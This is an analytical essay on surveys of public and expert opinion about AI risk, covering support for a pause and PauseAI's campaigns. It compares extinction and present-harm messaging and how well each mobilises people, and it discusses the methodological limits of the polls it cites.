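The two polls worded their questions differently, so the difference between 67% and 48% does not mean that support fell over a year in which the warnings grew louder. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed the idea, called the pause temporary and gave no reason to object. Politico gave one reason for a pause and one against. Support falls most when people can choose a slowdown instead. Many people who tell pollsters they want a pause would probably choose something milder if it were offered.

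Quinnipiac's "stop" answer is close to what PauseAI wants. By that measure, about three in ten Americans agree with PauseAI, and perhaps half would accept its position if the only alternative were to carry on as before. CBS News found that "very few" Americans wanted to go further and stop AI completely, although 18% of people in Britain would end development of the most powerful systems.

The CBS poll also gives a reason why people stop short of supporting a halt. Most Americans thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead, and 23% thought the reverse. The two results are compatible because only the Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose between these goals.

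Politico's pollsters asked people more directly whether they would accept their country falling behind in return for safer AI. The French were almost evenly split, with 42.6% willing and 40.2% unwilling. Half of French men were unwilling, compared with 31% of women. In Britain and Canada about 53% were willing. In the United States nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters wanted the country to keep up even if that meant taking risks. PauseAI would object that this is a false choice, since it wants an international agreement under which nobody falls behind. It would be fair to ask voters whether they would believe in such an agreement, but these questions did not cover that.

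### Agreement is not priority

It is easy to agree with a survey statement, and many people agree with statements that point in opposite directions. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) shows that 69.5% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so a campaigner who cites the first figure and a company that cites the second may be citing the views of the same people.

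People's priorities are a better guide to what they would vote or march for, and AI does not rank very high among them. In June 2026 the issues that people in Britain most often named as the main ones facing the country were the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%), according to the ONS (2026), the national statistics office. In April Chapman University asked 1,221 Americans what they were afraid of. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that corrupt officials came first, a new world war second, AI harming politics third (51.9%) and AI harming the economy seventh. AI therefore ranks higher among fears than among national problems, but even there people picked out harm to politics and the economy.

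People tend to think first of familiar harms from AI. When the ONS asked how AI might make people's lives worse, 81% mentioned difficulty telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent and 63% cybercrime. Britons in the December 2025 survey feared that AI might help make biological weapons or affect control of nuclear ones, but they thought these outcomes less likely than losing their privacy or seeing low-paid jobs disappear.

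Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, gave the Associated Press both kinds of answer. He named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his "No. 1 concern", and pictured driverless trucks on the interstate day and night. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said he didn't know where AI was "going to land". He could well have been among the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll, but he would be more likely to join a union picket than a PauseAI march.

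The claim that few people volunteer extinction as their main worry is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, because pollsters usually give people a list of worries to choose from. YouGov asked British adults to say in their own words what they wanted AI companies to know. They mostly described AI as useful for everyday work and gave less emphasis to worries about trust, control and misuse. But they had opted to chat with an AI interviewer, which presumably put off the people who dislike AI most.

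In March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to an earlier Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults that Birnbaum reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats this opposition and the fear of extinction as "two distinct channels". That seems right, and it is another reason to be wary of NBC's exit poll, which combined the two.

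### How much did September change?

Public opinion changed surprisingly little after the warnings on the questions that pollsters had asked before. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure was 55% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and 53% in September, after the warnings. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance, although 69% of those polled had followed the news about calls for a slowdown.

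Public worry about AI has grown since 2021. In a Pew survey in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, the lowest share since Pew began asking in 2021. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 31% to 55% over those five years, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026).

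Some apparent increases are partly due to different questions. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast in 2023, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's 2026 figures. But 19% of the 2023 respondents were uncertain, compared with almost none in the AP-NORC figures. Excluding uncertain respondents raises the 2023 figure to about 60% and reduces the rise from 15 points to roughly five.

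None of this measures fear of extinction, the subject of the September warnings. That fear was common well before then. *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's Future* (De Gent, 2023) reports a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults, in which 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. In December 2025, 75% of 1,287 British adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. One leading questionnaire doesn't explain this fear either. After critics objected to a YouGov poll on AI ending humanity, YouGov repeated it in 2023 with the questions reordered and new ones in front, and got much the same result.

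YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best comparison over time. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Because these polls were three years apart, they don't show when the change happened. The September news may have caused some of it, as may Trump's dismissal of the danger as a hoax. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks "very serious", by 53% to 29%, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Yet in Politico's poll 17% of both Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters thought destruction almost certain. A campaign that wants Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same platform still has supporters on both sides, but it has gained most of its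 new ones on the left.

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose far more sharply in September than worry did in the polls. Most likely, the news gave people who were already worried a reason to act, and made fewer people newly worried than the headlines suggested. In Britain, almost one in four adults told Opinium that the warnings had made them use AI less or give it up. But people are poor judges of why they do things, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in October that half still used AI every week.

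### What would settle the question

Pollsters could learn much of this by repeating the same questions. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and that most surveys cover a single moment. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a good start because it put the same core questions to about 1,320 American adults in February–March and again in June–July. Both waves came before the September warnings, so a third wave now would measure their lasting effect much better than comparing polls with different wording.

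Someone should also ask a representative sample what, if anything, worries them about AI, without first mentioning jobs, deepfakes or extinction. If one person in 50 brought up extinction, the campaigners who lead with it would be trying to change the public's priorities as well as speak for it. If one in five did, sceptics would be wrong to call it a fringe obsession.

Finally, surveys should ask people about the downsides of what they endorse. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) did this in part, reporting that 77% of Americans wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. But a delayed breakthrough is more abstract than a delayed cancer treatment. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) explains the technology and the concerns about it before asking about regulation, which should produce more considered answers, though the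 briefing's wording can bias them. A useful survey would ask whether people still want a pause if it delays new treatments by five years, and then whether they want one if China has agreed to pause as well. PauseAI's critics expect the first condition to sharply reduce support for a pause, and PauseAI is counting on the second to increase it.

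## How citizens' judgements of risk compare with experts'

Surveys that put the same questions to AI experts and the public have found that the experts expect much more good from AI but also think an AI disaster is more likely. This is evidence against the common assumption that citizens fear AI because they exaggerate a danger that experts know to be small.

### The same questions, put to both groups

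The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran two matching surveys in 2024, reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew questioned 5,410 adults recruited by random sampling and 1,013 experts who had written papers or given talks at 21 AI conferences. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole population of AI experts, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, which represent only the people who replied.

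| Pew, 2024 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
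| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | About 60% | 56% |

Experts and the public disagree about what AI will bring but largely agree about who should control it, so campaigners who ask for regulation have more expert support than those who say AI will make life worse. Experts were sometimes the more pessimistic group, with 62% expecting AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, against 33% of the public. Most of the experts therefore expected the kind of job losses that worried Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver.

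Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years, much as Pew had. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a positive impact. The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public's is more than double. The difference probably comes from LEAP's public panel, which consists largely of engaged people who had taken part in earlier research, rather than from a large improvement in public opinion. Other polls show worry rising over the same period.

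That panel still gave lower odds of disaster than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked all three groups how likely AI was to cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Respondents most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, then military systems, with deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

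One reason for the public's lower figure is that people expect AI to improve more slowly. In the spring survey, the median expert thought that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. People who expect weaker AI have less reason to fear a catastrophe, but they can still be very worried about losing their jobs to it. A representative sample of the public might also give higher odds of catastrophe than LEAP's rather optimistic panel.

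### What specialists rank first, and what users notice

Pew's experts work on AI in general, whereas Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists in its harms, from 37 countries, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks.

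Each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities (both 21.6%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The top two risks correspond to the campaigners' fears of misuse and misdirection. Loss of control is harder to find in the list because the study splits it between misalignment and dangerous capabilities, a category that also covers misuse.

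The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, if nobody adds new safeguards, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralisation. "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. The estimates are less alarming than they sound because the financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025 alone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

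The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, only 20% of the 826 whose invitations the researchers could track took part, and each panellist rated the severity of risks only in their own field.

Ordinary people put more weight on overreliance on AI than specialists did. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 exercise with 1,000 Americans, the top statement of 136 warned against relying too much on something people don't understand. One participant compared overreliance on AI to GPS, which she said had left her generation unable to remember routes. Saeri's experts placed overreliance eighth among their concerns and only 20th out of 24 for severity. The organisers of the 2023 exercise had removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, so the ranking can't show how many participants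 would have agreed with PauseAI.

In August 2025, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso (*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 2026). In one, a user with a sick dog asks Waso for help and it recommends euthanasia. Half the versions left out the failure and asked participants what might go wrong. People readily thought of false or poor answers, but rarely of earlier mistakes, such as in how a company had collected its training data or decided to release the product.

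Li and colleagues also recruited eight experts, but only to say which kind of failure each scenario showed, so the study doesn't compare public and expert estimates of risk. Four experts saw each scenario, and in three of the 24 scenarios at least two of them rejected the researchers' explanation. The public participants were not typical Americans, since 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of adults in a Pew survey.

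Campaigners' views are closer to the experts' than to those of Li's participants. The picture-book makers on the London march complained about training data, which most users overlook. Campaigners also agree with the experts about who is responsible. Saeri's experts gave AI developers and governments the main responsibility and affected people very little. Many of Li's participants thought users and the public should also help address the risks, and an earlier American survey that Li and colleagues cite found that people held governments and individuals more responsible than corporations.

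### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience joined in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

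The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Attendees chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares record as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates how much people changed their minds, because a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

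Newcomers' estimates of the risk shifted most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, for example that models trained on human writing might be easier to align. That could be true, but two people are far too few to show it. The newcomers' shift is better established, but its cause is unclear. They may have learned something the others already knew, or they may have been easier to persuade on an evening when the only invited guest argued for one side.

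The audience was not representative of the public, or even of Harvard, because people chose to attend an event with that title. The organisers had advertised it mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list, and 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. Of those, 42 had already heard a great deal about the topic or considered themselves experts, and one had heard nothing. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When pollsters used the same wording with American voters in 2023, 70% agreed, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 only about 40% did.

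The results also call for caution because attendees answered the second survey straight after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The study had no comparison group, and Soares, the speaker, was also an author. The results still show that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, and that people who already know the arguments mostly keep theirs.

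### Which experts?

The best-known poll of AI researchers dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them and asked about extinction in several ways. The median answer to the version that Kestin and Soares adapted was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A campaigner can therefore cite the mean, about one in six, while a sceptic cites the median, one in twenty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, which is apparently where PauseAI got the 14% in its flyer about the test flight. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction.

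These figures are now three years old and predate AI agents as ordinary products. LEAP is the closest replacement, but its question is narrower: whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The question excludes a future in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control, which PauseAI also fears.

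The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the gap doesn't come from a simple misunderstanding.

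| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, in Kestin and Soares | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried specialists in the same project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
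| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, companies unimpeded | Median 40–60% |

Superforecasters gave higher odds than the experts to AI causing an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, but they doubt that AI would go from causing a disaster of that size to ending civilisation. The two groups' records so far don't show which is right about that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from a 2022 contest and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate.

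People at AI companies who put a number on the risk tend to give high estimates. Hubinger's was above 10% within a decade, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong". These people chose to speak, and nobody knows what estimates their quieter colleagues would give.

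Academics' views are more varied. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics, his own field, but says it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country.

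Ethicists often object to which risks are being discussed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and left out harm that companies were already doing. The surveys above don't report ethicists' answers separately, so it is unclear how many agree.

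An expert's profession may matter less than this suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers 339 experts, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between individuals. So a person's job is a poor guide to their estimate, and how researchers recruit a panel matters a lot. In the 2022 contest, 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

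### Explaining the gaps

Lack of knowledge explains some of the differences between citizens' and experts' judgements. The public may underestimate how soon trucks will drive themselves and how quickly models are improving. But these gaps suggest that people would worry more about some risks if they were better informed. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it were more aware of its benefits. Experts don't always know the relevant arguments either. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the standard argument that AI would seek power.

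Trust explains less of the gap between the public and experts than one might expect, because most people in both groups lack it. In Pew's surveys, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Trust does help explain why university and company experts disagree.

The best-supported explanation is that the two groups expect AI to affect them differently. Three-quarters of Pew's experts thought AI would benefit them personally, while the public was more likely to expect harm (43%) than benefit (24%). Many experts have well-paid careers in AI, which probably affects their hopes for the country. Loakman and Lin (2026) raise this conflict of interest in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. They asked 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train on copyrighted material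 without consent, and 31% of the practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. They recruited through university mailing lists and social media, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an accident. Most practitioners (64%) were still against, so self-interest doesn't fully determine their views.

Question wording can produce larger differences than any of these. In research connected with the 2022 forecasting contest, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the phrasing changed. Most people have no settled number in mind and take cues from the form of the question. Experts need clear questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in the framing of a question that the panellists' own later judgements were meant to settle.

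### Dread, consent and expected deaths

Researchers had a general theory of why lay people and experts disagree about risk long before people worried about chatbots. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues later asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while a panel of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people also ranked risks higher if they dreaded them or if the risks were new and poorly understood. They most dreaded dangers that seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed.

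AI has nearly all the features that made nuclear power frightening. A bookkeeper in London did not choose for companies to train models that might replace her, and she can't inspect them or opt out. If Starr's finding applies to AI, she would tolerate much less risk from it than from her own car, even if she believed the two were equally dangerous.

The theory's account of experts fits AI badly. Experts on nuclear power could count past deaths, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe, so experts have to guess as well. Their guesses are often higher than the public's. They also consider more than deaths. The scale that Saeri's panel used covered privacy, civil rights and democratic norms too. Experts also care about consent, as they were as likely as the public to want more control over AI in their own lives.

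Even judged only by expected deaths, the AI risk that worries campaigners is hardly trivial. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so a 10% chance of losing that many by 2100 amounts to at least 80 million expected deaths. Road crashes would kill about as many by then at today's rate of roughly 1.2 million a year. LEAP's estimate for slow progress gives 16 million expected deaths from AI. On this measure, extra money might still be better spent on road safety, where the remedies are known to work.

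Slovic's contrast is also less well supported than its fame suggests. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the studies behind it in 2001 and found little firm evidence that experts judge risk differently from lay people, partly because the expert samples were small and the groups differed in other ways besides expertise.

### Facts or values?

Saeri and colleagues treat their own panel's disagreements about who is exposed to a risk as largely factual, so better evidence could resolve them, and those about who ought to be responsible for it as largely a matter of values. To tell which kind of disagreement divides citizens from experts, researchers would have to ask both groups how likely an outcome is and, separately, how likely it would have to be before they wanted companies to stop. Different answers to the first question would show that the groups disagree about facts, but if they differ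 only on the second, explaining the facts will not resolve their disagreement.

Experts and the public may expect AI to affect relationships in much the same way, but the public may mind more. In 2026, 68.4% of LEAP's experts and 66.7% of its public respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 57% of the public but only 37% of experts were highly concerned that AI would reduce connection between people. The two sets of surveys used different samples and questions, so someone should put both questions to the same people.

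Researchers could also improve on the Harvard event by assigning people at random to hear a worried expert, a sceptical one, both or neither, and questioning them again six months later. If newcomers who heard both sides ended up close to the experts, the original gap came mostly from differences in information. Researchers should report results separately for each type of expert, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* when they compared academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public.

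Asking AI researchers about the risks of another industry's technology, such as a chemical plant or a gene-editing trial near their homes, could show how much self-interest affects their judgement. If they were as cautious as everyone else about those risks, expertise would explain less of their calm about AI than they think.

Short-term forecasts can show which group understands the pace of AI better. In spring 2026 LEAP's panellists predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The public's median was three hours, the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes. Scores like this can discredit people who are consistently wrong about AI's abilities, but they are little evidence of whether a much stronger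 system would escape control.

The argument over extinction is probably mostly about facts, since a sceptic who came to believe in a 20% chance would presumably want drastic action too. The argument over training data is mostly about values, since an illustrator and an engineer could agree on how many commissions she will lose to AI and still disagree about whether a company should have asked before using her drawings.

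## Does talk of extinction or of present harms move people to act?

Soares's talk at Harvard raised some newcomers' estimates of the danger, but nobody checked whether any of them then wrote to a lawmaker or joined a march. Campaigners who want people to do such things disagree about what to say first. Some believe AI could kill everyone and think they should say so plainly. Others, including many who also fear extinction, think people act on harms that are close to their own lives and can be fixed, such as a noisy data centre or a chatbot that worsens a teenager's despair.

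### Why some campaigners lead with extinction

Honesty is one reason for campaigners who fear extinction to say so. A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone but talks only about water use is leaving out their main concern. Recruits who join over job losses may also feel tricked if they later learn that the organisers mainly feared extinction.

*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds a practical reason for candour. People judge which opinions are sensible partly by listening to those they trust, so each person who admits to being worried makes it easier for the next to do so. According to the article, a government would stop a race to superintelligence only if public concern about AI became one of the country's top two or three priorities. Concern about higher electricity bills seems unlikely to raise the issue that far.

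Present harms also tend to have remedies that leave superintelligence untouched, such as recycling a data centre's cooling water.

Surveys may understate how well extinction works as a recruiting message, because they report averages and a small movement needs only a few committed people. If a leaflet about extinction persuades one reader in 200 to volunteer every Saturday and leaves the other 199 unmoved, it will score badly in a survey but would still serve a group like PauseAI well.

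Lawmakers may also respond differently from the public. With three full-time staff, ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians across parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The figure comes from *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in which a technology entrepreneur otherwise argues that campaigners should stop opening with extinction.

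### Why others start closer to home

The same essay contrasts PauseAI's London march of February 2026 with the small-town petition that stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania. The comparison is unfair because marching takes much longer than signing a petition. The Statement on Superintelligence has far more signatures than the town's petition, but it drew them from the whole world. The petition had one clear advantage in that local officials could grant what its signers asked for.

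Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, blame human psychology for the failure of extinction warnings to produce a mass movement. They describe three barriers:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they tend to defend the beliefs they already hold.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic to them.
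- People engage better with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The forum essay keeps the paper's barriers about death and growth but replaces the one about personal experience with the claim that a story needs somebody to rescue, and extinction leaves nobody. That claim may be true, but it isn't in the paper.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they infer all this from research on other subjects, with no direct experiments on AI. They also have to explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which they credit with changing public opinion and policy. They argue that it worked because millions of viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That explanation supports the point about personal experience, but the film weakens the point about death, because it was full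 of death and evidently did not put people off.

Much of their evidence on public opinion comes from *On the Razor's Edge*, a June 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It was published by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI and employs both Trippenbach and Scala. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. When asked about particular effects of AI, 60% were concerned about relationships and 57% about jobs. Women and people on lower incomes worried more than average.

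Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one more part of an economy and a political system that already make their lives less secure, rather than as a problem in itself. If so, a campaigner who talks about insecure work can start from something people already believe, while one who talks about superintelligence has to persuade them of something new.

To find people who would be easy to mobilise, the foundation also sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions and picked out five that were both worried and inclined to take part in politics. People in one group, which it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI a great deal, protest more than most people and fear for their own jobs. Those in another, the "World Guardians", are older and better off, and worry about AI alongside climate change, so a single message is unlikely to suit both groups.

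### Did fear of losing control halve?

According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Seismic's survey found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This looks wrong, because the survey was carried out only once, in June 2025. The 67% must come from another poll, which may have worded the question differently. A real fall of that size would seriously undermine campaigners who lead with extinction.

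Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, don't report any such fall. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%, and cite the foundation's own survey among their sources. Campaigners on either side should not cite the 67% and 36% unless someone can produce the two questions.

### What the message tests found

The most direct test comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. Its randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, dated March 2026, compared 11 arguments about AI's harms by measuring how willing people were to act after reading about them. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, according to *extinction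 risk is not the right first sentence*.

The essay does not explain how the lab calculated the index. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the other scores to it. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it did about a seventh as well as the environment on whatever the lab was measuring, not that 14% of readers would act. If the lab divided its participants evenly, only about 315 people read each argument, so arguments with similar scores may not really differ. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is probably too large to be chance.

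By the end of the trial, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signatures are better evidence than stated intentions, but this figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which argument led people to sign.

Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the lab's account of its own trial, reports that job loss was the harm people most often raised unprompted, but it ranked well below the environment as a motive for action. Polls about people's worries may therefore be a poor guide to what they will act on. The lab also found that action was more closely associated with anger than with fear or anxiety. This is only a correlation, because the lab assigned people arguments, not emotions, and those already inclined to protest may be angrier.

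The lab wrote its article for climate organisers and their funders, who probably welcomed the result. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's earlier appeal on Manifund for money to do such research, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. The lab registered its plan in advance, which limits how far such sympathies could have influenced the analysis, and other researchers have found that environmental arguments have some effect. In an online experiment by Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and co-authors, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. It made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist.

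Trippenbach and colleagues ran their own test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed people four at a time, asking which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. Extinction ranked as high as fourth only among people aged 18 to 24.

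The two studies had similar results on extinction but on little else. Messages about jobs did best in America but came well behind those about the environment in Britain. The American study didn't test environmental messages, and the British trial, according to the essay, had no argument about children and AI companions. Trippenbach's focus groups suggest why jobs might do worse when researchers ask about action. People cared deeply about losing work but seldom connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

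A ranking also measures only how compelling messages are relative to each other. Somebody who finds a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction might act on either, or on neither. Three messages are also too few to represent a whole theme well. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message, in which somebody says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, the midpoint of the scale. One badly written sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

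That failed message also complicates the advice to tell vivid stories. Trippenbach and colleagues have good reasons for recommending stories about real victims. Focus group members kept bringing up two teenagers who died, Sewell Setzer, whose mother sued Character.AI, and Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until reports of Raine's suicide spread in August 2025. But in the message test, plain statements of risk about jobs and children did better than emotional storytelling. A story may need a real person in it, or a child, but three messages per theme are too few to tell.

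### Saying and doing

People are not very good at predicting what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes an experiment in which people said that a gentle, polite climate message would motivate them. When the researchers tested advertisements on 350,000 people, an urgent instruction combined with pictures of climate damage worked best. A test that asks Americans which message they find compelling could go wrong in the same way. An article on Resilience reports that in another study, of 59,440 people in 63 countries, "doom and gloom" messages about climate change were highly effective at getting people to share information. Sharing a post takes almost no effort, but the result suggests that people don't always turn away from frightening news.

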